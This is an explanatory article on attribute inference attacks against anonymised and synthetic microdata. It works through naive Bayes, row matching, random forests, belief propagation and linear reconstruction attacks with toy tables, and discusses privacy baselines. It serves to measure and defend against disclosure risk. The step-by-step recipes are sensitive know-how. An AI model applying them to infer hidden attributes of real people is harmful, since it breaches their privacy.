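# Attribute inference attacks on anonymised microdata

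## What is anonymised microdata, and what can it reveal about a person?

Microdata has one record per person or household, unlike the totals and averages that fill most statistical publications. Before sharing microdata, an organisation usually anonymises it by removing the names and often altering some of the values. The resulting table, which is published or given to researchers, is called the release. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker combines the release with a few facts they already have about a person, the target. From these known attributes, such as age, sex and district, the attacker uses the release to predict a hidden attribute, such as income or diagnosis. The attacker does not need names in the table and often does not need to find the target's row, so precautions that only stop names being matched to rows can do little against such an attack.

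### Why organisations release it

Published totals cover only what a statistical office chose to tabulate. The Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS)* contains records of individual people and housing units from the yearly American Community Survey, so anyone can use it to make tables that the bureau never made. The bureau released its first broad public file in 1963, a one-in-a-thousand sample of the 1960 census. Its 2024 file covers about one percent of the US population, according to the bureau. Other countries also release microdata. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census of Population and Housing* (2023) offers microdata for analytical research and describes it as the most detailed information available from that country's census.

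Health data is shared too. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held nearly a hundred attributes per medical encounter for about 135,000 employees and their families. Believing the data anonymous, it gave one copy to researchers and sold another to industry. A 2018 US act also requires federal agencies to publish their data in open, machine-readable formats where appropriate, according to *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide for those agencies.

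### How publishers anonymise a table

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) describes the purpose of anonymisation as protecting the people in the data while retaining the data's statistical properties. These aims conflict, and each method gives up some of one to keep more of the other.

Removing names, addresses and identity numbers from microdata takes away almost nothing that researchers need, but it protects people very little. Sweeney showed this with the Massachusetts insurance data. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. William Weld, the governor at the time, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only he lived in his ZIP code. The insurance data listed the same three attributes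 alongside diagnoses, so she could pick out his medical records. She had earlier estimated from 1990 census figures that ZIP code, sex and birth date probably made 87 percent of Americans unique. Such attributes are called quasi-identifiers. They don't name anyone, but an outsider can know them and use them to match records to people.

Coarsening makes values less precise, for example by reducing a birth date to a birth year or dropping the last digits of a ZIP code. Top-coding is a form of coarsening that groups the highest values together. One of the two standards in the US health privacy rules, for instance, puts everyone over 89 into a single category. Suppression deletes a value, or the whole record if the person is too unusual to hide. Both methods leave data that are still true but less detailed.

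Other methods deliberately put false values into the table. In swapping, the publisher exchanges values between similar records. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of swapping families between two similar towns in one county. The county's average number of children per family stays the same, but nobody can be fully certain that a given record belongs to a given household. Careless swapping can destroy real relationships between columns. Noise addition changes values by small random amounts, so a person aged 84 may appear as 79.

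Synthetic data goes further by replacing the real records with artificial ones drawn from a model fitted to them, so no row in a fully synthetic release belongs to a real person. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), which tested fourteen attacks on synthetic and conventionally anonymised tables, reports that statistical agencies, hospital systems and financial firms are evaluating synthetic data as a successor to the older methods. Some generators also satisfy differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change what the publisher releases, with the limit set by a number called epsilon.

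Most real releases combine several of these methods. For its public microdata, the US Census Bureau has published only a sample, swapped a small number of records with similar ones from neighbouring areas, top-coded extreme answers and named only large geographic areas, according to the National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025). The Department of Commerce's order of 4 June 2026, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, makes coarsening the preferred method, allows suppression as a last resort and forbids "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to certain entries. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban broadly and counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so its mix of methods has to change. The order does not apply to existing files, and the bureau expects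 to finish moving the American Community Survey to permitted methods by 2029.

The department says its reason is accuracy. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) replied in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the two remaining methods protect people only by reducing what is published, and that small places will lose the most data. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people.

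### The rule of k

Coarsening and suppression are also the usual way to achieve k-anonymity, the best-known rule for anonymised tables. A release is k-anonymous if every combination of known attributes in it appears in at least k records. If k is 4, an outsider who looks for a person by age, sex and ZIP code will find at least four matching records and cannot tell which is the right one.

The publisher has to decide beforehand which attributes an outsider might know. Sweeney explicitly assumed that the publisher can do this, and conceded that a publisher who gets it wrong may release data that is less anonymous than the rule suggests. The rule also constrains only those attributes, not the column the attacker wants to read.

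### Three things a release can give away

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, set out the usual division. Re-identification means establishing which record belongs to which named person, as Sweeney did with the governor. Membership inference means establishing whether a person's record was in the original data at all, which can be damaging by itself if, say, everyone in the table is a patient of an HIV clinic. Attribute inference means learning a characteristic of the person, and it can succeed when the attacker has no idea which record is theirs.

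A low re-identification rate therefore does not show that a dataset is protected against attribute inference. d'Entremont and colleagues tried to re-identify people in a sample of Google searches, because the European Commission requires Google's parent company to share anonymised search data with competitors. They targeted 98,501 real, named people and found the records of 0.094 percent of them, below the threshold they had set in advance. But this figure covers only re-identification, and they point out that the Commission's measures and tests do not explicitly address inference.

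*ℓ-Diversity*, a paper by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues on what k-anonymity misses, illustrates the difference with an invented hospital table of twelve inpatients. The publisher has made the table 4-anonymous by shortening the ZIP codes, grouping the ages and suppressing nationality altogether. The records fall into three groups.

| Records | ZIP code | Age | Medical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
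| 1 to 4 | begins 130 | under 30 | heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 5 to 8 | begins 1485 | 40 or over | cancer (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| 9 to 12 | begins 130 | 30 to 39 | cancer (4) |

Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to this hospital. She knows that he is 31 and that his ZIP code is 13053, so his record must be number 9, 10, 11 or 12. She cannot tell which, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns Bob's diagnosis even though the data satisfies the rule.

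Bob's neighbour knew he was in the table only because of the ambulance. Without that knowledge, the four cancer patients in their thirties would have been weak evidence about Bob, who might never have gone to the hospital.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack, and their rough calculation suggests that the problem is not rare. They assume 60,000 records and a hidden attribute with three equally common values that are unrelated to the known attributes. Making the table 5-anonymous gives about 12,000 groups of five. Each of the other four people in a group has the same value as the first with probability 1/3, so all five share a value in one group out of 81 on average. That makes about 148 groups, or 740 people, whose hidden value anyone can read off. Real data is less evenly spread, and Machanavajjhala and colleagues say that a real table might not split into so many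 groups. But hidden attributes are usually related to age, sex and district, which makes people in a group more likely to share a value. Even the small 2-anonymous table Sweeney used to illustrate her rule has this problem, because its only two records for Black women born in 1965 both list hypertension.

The obvious repair is to require some variety of hidden values in every group, and ℓ-diversity is a rule of that kind.

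### From reading off to predicting

Different diseases within a group make the attacker less certain, but the attacker can still guess well. Alice also has a pen-friend in the hospital, Umeko, who is 21, Japanese and lives in ZIP code 13068. Umeko's record is one of the first four. Two of these show heart disease and two show a viral infection, so going by the records alone, each is equally likely. But Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, and concludes that Umeko almost certainly has the infection.

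Machanavajjhala and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. For each possible condition, Alice counts the records in the group that have it and multiplies the count by a weight. The weight is how common the condition is among people exactly like Umeko, divided by how common it is among everyone who would fall into the group. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the probability that Umeko has that condition. As a made-up example, suppose heart disease is a tenth as common among people like Umeko as among everyone who would fall into the group, while infections are equally common in both. With two records of each condition, heart disease scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and infection scores 2 × 1 = 2, so the probability of infection is 2 / 2.2, or about 91 percent.

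Alice is sure about Bob and nearly sure about Umeko, so her certainty about them differs in degree. Garfinkel and colleagues cite a similar argument, that re-identification and the outright disclosure of an attribute are just high-confidence cases of inference.

Alice used a weight from outside the table because the publisher had suppressed nationality. A large release with many columns often contains enough information to estimate such weights. Suppose a release has 100,000 rows with age band, sex, district, occupation and income, and the target's exact combination of known attributes matches six rows, three with a high income and three with a low one. Those six rows don't help, but a few thousand other rows share the target's occupation. If four in five of those people have a high income, in every district and age band, then "high" is clearly the better guess. Machine learning is good at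 finding and combining many such regularities.

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of attributes go with which answer from rows where the answer is known, then predicts the answer for a new row. Most classifiers also give a probability for each possible answer. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the people it assigns a 0.8 probability of high income do have a high income.

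The attacker trains the classifier on the release to predict the hidden attribute from the known ones, then enters the target's details. Golob and colleagues stress that this also works on synthetic data, although no row there belongs to the target and there is no group of records to hide the target among. The table still contains the link between occupation and income, because researchers want the data for such relationships.

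An attacker's predictions can be wrong, so attacks are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a given value whom the attack correctly finds. Suppose Alice had tried to find every cancer patient in the hospital table, but made a prediction only when everyone in a group had the same diagnosis. She would have named four people, all correctly, for a precision of 100 percent. The table has a fifth cancer patient, in the group aged 40 or over, so her recall would have been 80 percent. Francis observes that selective attacks like this are common, and that an attacker may target only the outliers.

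A high success rate alone does not show that an attack has harmed anyone's privacy. Garfinkel and colleagues say that the risk of inference cannot be eliminated while the data contain any information, and they speak of a breach of confidentiality only where the person's own data improved the guess. A classifier trained on the income table would often be right even about a person who was never in the table. An attack should therefore be judged against a baseline, the success rate possible without the target's own record.

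## How does an attacker turn a released table into a predictor?

Before testing an attack, researchers write down what the attacker has and what the attacker wants. They call this the threat model. Golob and colleagues express theirs as a function. Call the release S, the known attributes K and the hidden attributes H. An attack is any function f that takes the release and one target's known values and returns a guess for each hidden value:

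f(S, the target's values for K) → a guess for each of the target's values for H

Alice's attack on Bob fits this form. S was the hospital table, K was his age and ZIP code, and H was his diagnosis.

Golob and colleagues give their attacker nothing else, so the attacker has no original data, doesn't know the settings of the software that made the release, and has no facts about anyone else in it. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, call this the no-box setting. They use "black-box" for an attacker who knows exactly how the generator works, and "white-box" for one who can read its internal parameters. Golob and colleagues call their own no-box attacker "black-box", so the term can mean different amounts of knowledge in different papers. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*,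 assume an attacker in between, who can run the method that made the synthetic table because they know which method it was and what settings it used. A publisher gives attackers this knowledge when it documents its method.

Francis allows the known attributes to be any set of facts that are true of the target, not just ordinary columns. For instance, the attacker may know that someone is between 20 and 25, has been to hospital ten times and has never visited Paris. The hidden attribute can be any statement that is either true or false, such as "had cancer". He also distinguishes between attackers who target everyone alike and those who pick out beforehand the people who look easy to attack, such as those with very high salaries.

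A tester has to choose K, the information the attacker is assumed to have, and a wrong choice can overstate or understate the risk. Golob and colleagues list this choice among the problems they leave open.

### Where the training rows come from

A release gives the classifier thousands of rows to learn from. The attacker could also use auxiliary data, a separate dataset about similar people, such as an older survey from the same region. Alice used outside knowledge like this when she guessed Umeko's illness from the rarity of heart disease among Japanese people.

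The software works the same way on the release and on auxiliary data, but only the release can contain information from the target's own record, unless the target also answered the auxiliary survey. A guess from auxiliary data would be just as good if the publisher had released nothing, so researchers use such data mainly to measure how much the release adds. Lautraite and colleagues split each original dataset in half, made a synthetic table from one half and left the other alone. They then trained the same simple classifier once on the synthetic table and once on the untouched half, taking each column in turn as the hidden attribute. Their attacker never uses the untouched half, which serves only for comparison.

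### The standard attack

Golob and colleagues trace the usual recipe to *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, a 2022 paper by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso. It treats the release as training data:

1. The attacker keeps the columns that match facts they have about the target, and codes those facts the way the release does. If the release gives ages in ten-year bands, 36 becomes "30 to 39".
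2. The hidden column becomes the label, the thing to predict.
3. The attacker fits a classifier to all the rows, real or synthetic.
4. The attacker enters the target's known attributes.
5. The classifier returns a probability for each possible value, and the attacker takes the most probable one.
6. If that probability is above a threshold chosen by the attacker, it becomes the guess. If not, the attacker abstains.

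To predict a second hidden attribute, the attacker repeats the steps with that attribute as the label. If the attribute is a number, such as income in dollars, the attacker either trains a regression model to predict the number or divides its range into bins and trains a classifier to predict the bin. Francis uses twenty bins. The same fitted classifier works for every target, so attacking ten thousand people takes little more effort than attacking one.

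The procedure is easy to follow by hand on a small table. Suppose a town publishes the twelve rows below, with everyone in their twenties and thirties listed as age 30 and everyone in their forties and fifties listed as age 50.

| Row | Age | Sex | District | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | woman | North | high |
| 2 | 30 | woman | North | high |
| 3 | 30 | woman | North | high |
| 4 | 30 | woman | North | high |
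| 5 | 30 | woman | North | low |
| 6 | 50 | woman | North | high |
| 7 | 50 | man | North | high |
| 8 | 30 | man | North | low |
| 9 | 30 | woman | South | low |
| 10 | 30 | man | South | low |
| 11 | 50 | woman | South | low |
| 12 | 50 | man | South | low |

The target is Carla, who is 36 and lives in the North district. The attacker wants to know whether her income is high.

### By hand with naive Bayes

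An attacker can build a naive Bayes classifier just by counting rows. For each possible income, the attacker takes the share of rows with that income and multiplies it by how common each of Carla's known values is among those rows.

| | High income (6 rows) | Low income (6 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rows | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| Age 30 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Woman | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| North | 6/6 | 2/6 |
| Product | 0.278 | 0.056 |

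The probability of a high income is 0.278 / (0.278 + 0.056), or 83 percent. Age does not change the odds, because age 30 is equally common in both columns. Living in the North multiplies the odds by three and being a woman multiplies them by five thirds, so the odds are five to one.

The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the shares as if age, sex and district were unrelated among people with the same income level. In real data they are usually related, which makes the probabilities too extreme. Small counts can also produce probabilities of zero. Nobody from the South has a high income in this table, so any target from the South would get a zero probability of high income, whatever their age and sex. Software usually avoids this by adding one to every count. Each attribute here has two possible values, so this raises every total by two and lowers Carla's probability to 78 percent.

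### By hand with best row match

Best row match is the attack Francis built into his measuring software. The attacker finds the row most like the person they know and reads the remaining attributes from it. Francis says any recipient of the data might think to try this.

Francis measures how alike two rows are with the Gower distance, which runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for completely different ones. The distance is the average of one number per known attribute. For a category such as sex, the number is 0 if the two values agree and 1 if they don't. For a quantity such as age, it is the difference between the two values divided by the range of that column. If a table lacks one of the known attributes, Francis counts it as a mismatch, which lets the attack run across several released tables at once.

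Carla's age differs by six years from the age of 30 in rows 1 to 5. The column's range is 20, so age contributes 6/20 = 0.3. Sex and district contribute nothing, so her distance from each of these rows is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Row 6 is the next closest, with an age contribution of 14/20 and a distance of 0.23. The attacker keeps every row tied for the smallest distance, here rows 1 to 5, and predicts the most common income among them. Four of the five incomes are high, so the prediction for Carla is high.

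Francis then attaches a confidence score to the guess:

score = (1 − distance) × (matching rows with the commonest value / all matching rows)

For Carla, the score is (1 − 0.1) × 4/5 = 0.72. It is lower when even the best rows fit poorly or when they differ on the attribute being predicted.

The two methods agree about Carla but differ about David, who is 52 and also lives in the North. Only row 7 is close to him, at a distance of 0.03. It shows a high income, and because it is the only match, agreement is complete and the score is 0.97. Naive Bayes gives David equal probabilities of high and low income, because most men in the table have low incomes, most Northerners have high ones, and the two products are equal. An attacker with a threshold of 0.7 would guess that David has a high income when matching rows but abstain when using naive Bayes.

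Which of them to believe depends on how the publisher made row 7. If the town suppressed some records and left the rest alone, row 7 may well be David's own record. If the table is synthetic, row 7 could be an accident of the random draw. The formula doesn't account for how many rows support a guess, and Francis describes it as a first attempt that he has not tried to optimise. He uses the score only to rank guesses by the same method from most to least trustworthy. Carla's 0.72 is not a 72 percent probability, and it can't be compared with the 83 percent from naive Bayes.

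The version of row matching by Giomi and colleagues also uses the Gower distance, but by default it relies on a single row even when several tie, and it ignores how good the match is. Stadler and colleagues accept only a perfect match and otherwise use a classifier. Annamalai and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues in which the attacker completes the target's record with each possible hidden value in turn and keeps the value that brings the record closest to some row of the synthetic table.

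Setting the threshold is harder for a real attacker than for a researcher, because the attacker has no true answers to check guesses against. The attacker can withhold part of the release and test on that, but if the release is synthetic, an attacker who guesses correctly for 80 percent of the withheld rows can't assume the same rate for real people. In a related experiment, Golob and colleagues used withheld synthetic rows to learn which of several classifiers to trust for which kind of person. This did worse than the best single classifier, which they attribute to real people being distributed differently from the synthetic rows.

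### What stronger classifiers do differently

Naive Bayes gives every attribute one fixed weight, so it cannot represent a rule such as "age matters in the North but not in the South", which the twelve rows hint at. A decision tree can represent such a rule because it splits the rows by whichever attribute best separates high from low incomes, then splits each part again. Here it would split first by district, since all four Southern rows have low incomes, and only the Northern rows would need a further split. A single tree can easily fit chance patterns in the data. To reduce this risk, a random forest grows many trees, each from a random resample of the rows and with a random choice of attributes at each split, and averages their predictions. Golob and colleagues grew 25 trees per hidden attribute, and this was the strongest on average of their classifiers that treat each hidden attribute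 separately.

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k rows closest to the target and predicts the most common value among them, without building a model. Best row match is a similar method. Golob and colleagues set k to 1, so the attack simply looks up the value in the closest row, which makes it well suited to releases that still contain real records. Lautraite and colleagues used five neighbours, which slightly reduces the influence of any single row.

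A neural network turns the known attributes into numbers and passes them through layers of weighted sums. During training, the software gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on the rows of the release. All the rows shape the same set of weights, so a network tends to learn broad patterns rather than the details of single rows, unless it is large or trains for too long. The usual precaution is to hold back some rows and stop training when the predictions for those rows no longer improve.

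TabPFN departs from the recipe because the attacker doesn't fit it to the release. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its developers trained it in advance on a very large number of artificial prediction problems. In effect, it has learned how to learn from a small table. The attacker inputs the rows of the release together with the target's known attributes, and the model outputs a prediction in a single pass. Because TabPFN has size limits, Golob and colleagues gave it a random 1,024 rows of each release, and used a random forest instead whenever a hidden attribute had more than ten possible values.

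An attacker can also combine several classifiers' predictions by voting. Different methods predict correctly for different people, but Golob and colleagues could not tell from a target's known attributes which method to trust for that person, and voting did not beat their best single attack.

### Predicting hidden attributes from one another

All of these methods predict each hidden attribute separately. If the attacker wants income, housing and occupation, three classifiers produce three guesses that may be inconsistent. But a release also shows how the hidden attributes are related, and several attacks are designed to use those relationships.

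Chaining is the simplest method. The attacker predicts one hidden attribute, treats the guess as known, and uses it with the other known attributes to predict the next. Golob and colleagues start with the attribute that the known ones determine best, so that later predictions depend on the most reliable guesses. An early mistake still affects every later prediction. They also built a transformer that predicts the hidden attributes in sequence. It reduces this problem by drawing 32 complete sets of guesses for each target and averaging the resulting probabilities.

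CoBP-RA, the strongest attack the paper proposes, lets the predictions for all the hidden attributes inform one another. It first trains an ordinary random forest for each hidden attribute, which gives probabilities for that attribute's possible values. It then arranges all the attributes, known and hidden, in a tree (a network without loops) by linking the pairs that are most strongly related in the release. The known attributes are fixed at the target's true values. Finally, it corrects the probabilities using belief propagation, a standard procedure in which each attribute's probabilities adjust those of its neighbours in the tree.

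Take just two hidden attributes, with invented numbers. The random forest gives a target a 50 percent chance of a high income and a 90 percent chance of owning a home. The attacker looks at the 100 rows of the release closest to the target in the known attributes. Fifty have high incomes, fifty are homeowners, and forty are both. If income and ownership were unrelated, only 25 would be both, so the combination is 40/25 = 1.6 times as common as chance. The combination of low income and ownership appears in ten rows, or 0.4 times chance, and by the same count a high-income renter scores 0.4 and a low-income renter 1.6. The evidence from housing is then:

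- for a high income: 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48
- for a low income: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.52

The forest gave the two incomes equal chances, so the chance of a high income rises to 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.52), or 74 percent. But the 90 percent for housing is itself a guess, so CoBP-RA raises 1.48 and 0.52 to a power between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the sending attribute becomes less certain. A 90/10 split gives a power of about 0.53, which lowers the chance of a high income to 64 percent. An evenly split attribute gets a power of zero, so it has no effect on the prediction.

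The attacker counts only the nearest 100 rows to avoid using the same information twice. Across a whole release, homeowners may have higher incomes simply because they are older, and the random forest has already used the target's age. Among rows that resemble the target, age is roughly constant, so any remaining link between home ownership and income is new information. If no link remains, every ratio is 1 and the attack gives the random forest's answer, apart from a small final adjustment that pulls the guesses towards the overall frequencies in the release. This happens quite often in practice, since CoBP-RA beat the plain forest by less than two points on average.

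Other attacks fill in all the hidden attributes at once. The attacker uses the released table to fit the kind of generator that publishers use to make synthetic data, sets the known attributes to the target's values, and samples the rest.

Golob and colleagues built one such attack, CondMST, from a generator that learns the relationships within small groups of columns. They built two more from diffusion models. The first trains a network to estimate random noise added to the hidden columns while the known columns stay clean. In the attack, the hidden columns start as pure noise, which the network removes over 2,000 small steps. Before each step, the software resets the known columns to the target's true values, so the hidden values depend on them. The second, CondRePaint, borrows a technique for filling gaps in pictures. At each stage it adds as much noise to the known values as the hidden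 ones have, and it repeats each step several times until the known and hidden values fit together.

Filling in all the missing attributes together gives a coherent person, but not necessarily the best guess for each attribute. If 80 percent of people like the target have high incomes, an attacker who always guesses "high" is right 80 percent of the time. A generator that produces "high" 80 percent of the time is right in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. Golob and colleagues reduce this loss in CondMST by drawing only from the most probable tenth of an attribute's values. Simple classifiers beat their diffusion attacks, which have no such correction.

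### Solving for everyone at once

Annamalai and colleagues had already taken a different approach that didn't involve fitting a classifier. A useful synthetic table must reproduce the statistics of the original, so an attacker who knows enough of those statistics and knows who is in the original data can try to work backwards to the individuals. The idea comes from older attacks on databases that answered statistical questions with slightly inaccurate numbers.

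Their attacker knows more than the one Golob and colleagues assume, and has a list of the known attributes of everyone in the original data. The list might come from a register or an earlier release without the sensitive column. The hidden attribute has two values, such as high and low income. For each person i on the list, the attacker defines an unknown t_i between 0 (low) and 1 (high).

Next, the attacker takes a group defined by two known attributes, such as married people with jobs, and finds the share of that group with a high income in the synthetic table. If the share is 40 percent and the list has 50 married people with jobs, about 20 of them should have high incomes. The attacker multiplies by the group's true size because the synthetic table will have somewhat too many or too few such people by chance. This correction alone improved accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

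Every group gives one equation of this kind, and every person belongs to many groups. The equations never fit perfectly, so the attacker uses a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under simple constraints. It chooses all the t_i together so as to make the total error as small as possible:

minimise the sum over all groups of | expected number with high income − sum of t_i in the group |

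The attacker then rounds the target's t_i to 0 or 1.

A toy example, with groups defined by a single attribute, shows how this can reveal one person's income. Eva and Finn are the only nurses on the list, and Finn and Grace are the only people over fifty. The release suggests that everyone over fifty has a high income and that half the nurses do. If so, Finn and Grace have high incomes, and Eva must be the nurse who doesn't. The attacker can infer this even if no row in the release resembles Eva, and even though neither group contains only her.

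Two people with identical known attributes would appear in the same groups, so the equations could not distinguish them. Annamalai and colleagues therefore tested only targets whose combination of known attributes was unique. In their experiments, the attack did about as well as row matching and a classifier on most generators, and clearly better on one. Golob and colleagues later found that it did not beat a random forest or a neural network even on attributes with two values, and that it becomes unworkable as the number of values grows.

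### Language models

An attacker might also use a language model instead of fitting a predictor. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes such an attack on free text. The attacker puts a person's writing into a prompt, with instructions before and after it, and the model returns guesses at attributes such as age, location and gender. The attacker improves only the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

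In this attack, the auxiliary data is what the model learned in training about how people of different ages or places write. The attack uses no released table, so its results give little guidance on tables. An attacker could put a few hundred rows of a release into the prompt, followed by the target's known attributes, and the model would then do roughly what TabPFN does. Experiments on tables are needed to show whether it would do this better, and TabPFN is a strong competitor because it is specialised for the task and needs very little compute.

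On the publisher's side, some language models now generate synthetic tables. Golob and colleagues did not test their attacks on such tables, but the attacks would run on them unchanged because they need only the published rows. The researchers also used AI for some of the work of attacking, and disclose that two Claude models installed software, ran experiments and queried the results.

### The same calculation as filling in missing data

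Statisticians use imputation to estimate missing values in a table. If a patient skips the question about smoking, the analyst estimates the answer from the patient's age, sex and other replies, using data from people who did answer. An attacker can use the same method, treating the target's unknown attribute as the missing answer and the released records as the data from people who answered.

Standard imputation programs work much like these attacks. MissForest, a common one, fills gaps with random forests, and Golob and colleagues note that fitting it to a release is essentially their random-forest attack. Another standard method, MICE, predicts the incomplete columns one after another from the rest, which is chaining. They conclude that every better imputer is also a better attack. The only difference they see is whether the user intends to restore values that a data holder lost or to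 infer values that it withheld.

An attack differs from ordinary imputation in two practical ways. In imputation, missing values are scattered through the table, and the analyst must consider why they are missing, since heavy smokers, for example, may be more likely to skip a question about smoking. In an attack, the hidden column is complete in the release and missing for every target, which makes the attacker's task easier. The second difference is the aim. Statisticians often fill a gap with a random plausible value, because always choosing the most likely one would make the population look more uniform than it is. An attacker chooses the most likely value because the aim is to be right about one person.

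The similarity between attribute inference and imputation casts doubt on what a successful attack proves. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) studied attacks on trained models rather than tables, and found that attacks without access to a model's internals revealed little that imputation would not have.

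## When is a correct prediction a loss of privacy?

Francis gives the example of an attacker who uses a release about jobs to predict the sex of some construction workers in it, and gets 98 percent right. Francis supposes that 98 percent of construction workers are men, so the attacker only has to answer "male" every time. The same answer would be right just as often for construction workers whose records were never in the release, so the attacker has learned only about construction workers in general.

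Whether this attack looks harmful depends on the baseline. The attack is right 98 percent of the time, so it gains nothing over a baseline of 98 percent. It seems to gain 48 points if the baseline is 50 percent, which is what guessing from the overall split between men and women might give, and a publisher who believed that might withhold a harmless and useful table.

### People outside the data

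The usual argument for a baseline starts from the fact that data can reveal things about people who are not in it. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrated this in 2006 with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose someone knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights by nationality then lets them work out her height, whether or not it includes her record. A publisher can therefore promise only that a person's own record makes little difference to what others learn, which is what differential privacy promises.

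Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, base their rule on the premise that a release does not violate the privacy of someone who is not in the data and is independent of everyone who is. If that is right, an attacker's success at predicting such people's attributes is not a loss of privacy and can serve as the baseline. Only success above that baseline counts as a loss.

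Francis and Wagner also considered two other ways to decide which inferences to allow, and rejected both. If the publisher could declare some inferences acceptable, it could excuse any leak. Researchers could instead allow whatever an attacker can work out from statistics that are already public, but the earlier publication may itself have been unsafe. They conclude that a technical rule has to derive the baseline from the dataset itself.

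### The commonest value

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value of the hidden attribute. It is easy to compute and identifies some very weak attacks. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans found that this guess was right about race for 78 percent of people in a large US census sample, while an earlier published attack was right for 65 percent.

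But this baseline ignores the known attributes, so it is too low whenever they help predict the hidden one. An attack that beats it may have used only the link between occupation and sex. This error always overstates the risk. Francis describes a 2014 study by Elliot that used this baseline and found synthetic survey data safe. A higher baseline could only have strengthened that finding, whereas it could overturn a finding that data are unsafe.

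Random guessing is an even weaker baseline. *When Machine Learning Models Leak* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2022) uses it to evaluate an attack on a classifier that predicts whether Dutch residents will move house within two years. The attacker could infer sensitive attributes of people in the classifier's training data and, with somewhat less success, of people outside it. Retraining the classifier on synthetic records did not make the attack harder. Both results suggest that most of the attacker's success came from general patterns, but a comparison with random guessing cannot show this.

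### Held-out people

A better baseline is the same attack's success on held-out people, who come from the same population but whose records did not go into the release. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave this comparison a formal definition for attacks on trained models. They imagine a game. The researchers draw a dataset from a population and train a model on it. They toss a coin, and depending on the result they pick a target either from the dataset or from the population at large. The attacker gets the target's known attributes and access to the model, but doesn't know how the coin fell, and guesses the hidden attribute. The attacker's advantage is

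advantage = P(correct guess | target from the dataset) − P(correct guess | target from the population)

For the construction workers, the advantage is 98 − 98 = 0. For a released table, the advantage is the memorisation gap, which Golob and colleagues measured for many kinds of release.

Yeom and colleagues also worked out when an attack of this kind gains an advantage. Their attacker knows the outcome that the model predicts, such as a patient's dose of a drug, and everything about the patient except one attribute with two equally common values. The attacker feeds the model each value and guesses the one whose prediction is closer to the real outcome. The attacker's success depends on how much the unknown attribute changes the prediction and how large the model's errors are. The table applies their formula to invented numbers, with a typical error of 0.5 for people in the training data and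 2 for everyone else.

| Shift caused by the hidden attribute | Correct for people in the data | Correct for others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| 2 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

In the bottom row, the attacker's advantage is close to zero because the attacker is almost never wrong about people in the data or about outsiders. The hidden attribute matters so much to the outcome that anyone who knows the general relationship can infer it. People in the data are at risk in the middle row, where the model fits its training records much better than other records and the attacker exploits the difference.

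Yeom and colleagues point out that, under this definition, an attacker could inflate the advantage by deliberately guessing badly whenever the target seems to be an outsider. They considered replacing the attack on outsiders with the best possible guesser who knows the whole population's statistics but has no access to the model. They decided against this because a model that had merely learned a general trend well could then appear to leak. They also argue that deliberate bad guessing does little harm to the measure, since an attacker who can tell outsiders from members has already inferred membership, which is itself a loss of privacy.

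Stadler et al. and Giomi et al. both tested synthetic tables by comparing predictions about people in the original data with predictions about people outside it. Ideally, the researcher makes two releases, one with the target's record and one without, and attacks both. Repeating this for thousands of targets takes a lot of computation, so testers often remove a whole group of people at once.

### The best model on the original data

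Francis objects that this still sets the baseline too low, because the predictions about outsiders are made from an anonymised table. Swapping, noise and synthesis blur real patterns, so predictions from such a table are on average no better than predictions from the original, and often worse. The attack itself may also predict poorly. Francis therefore removes the target from the original data, trains the best available model on the remaining unaltered records, and uses the model's success as the baseline.

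Francis and Wagner showed how much the choice of baseline can matter, using a table of 10,127 bank customers. They set aside 3,039 customers and trained simple models on the other 7,088, once on the real records and once on a synthetic version. The two baselines were close for most attributes, but not for revolving credit balance. Models trained on real records predicted it to within 5 percent of the true value for nearly every held-out customer, while those trained on synthetic records did so for roughly a fifth. A publisher using the lower figure could mistake an ordinary statistical inference for a leak. The publisher also could not tell that the synthetic table had destroyed a strong pattern it could have kept without exposing anyone.

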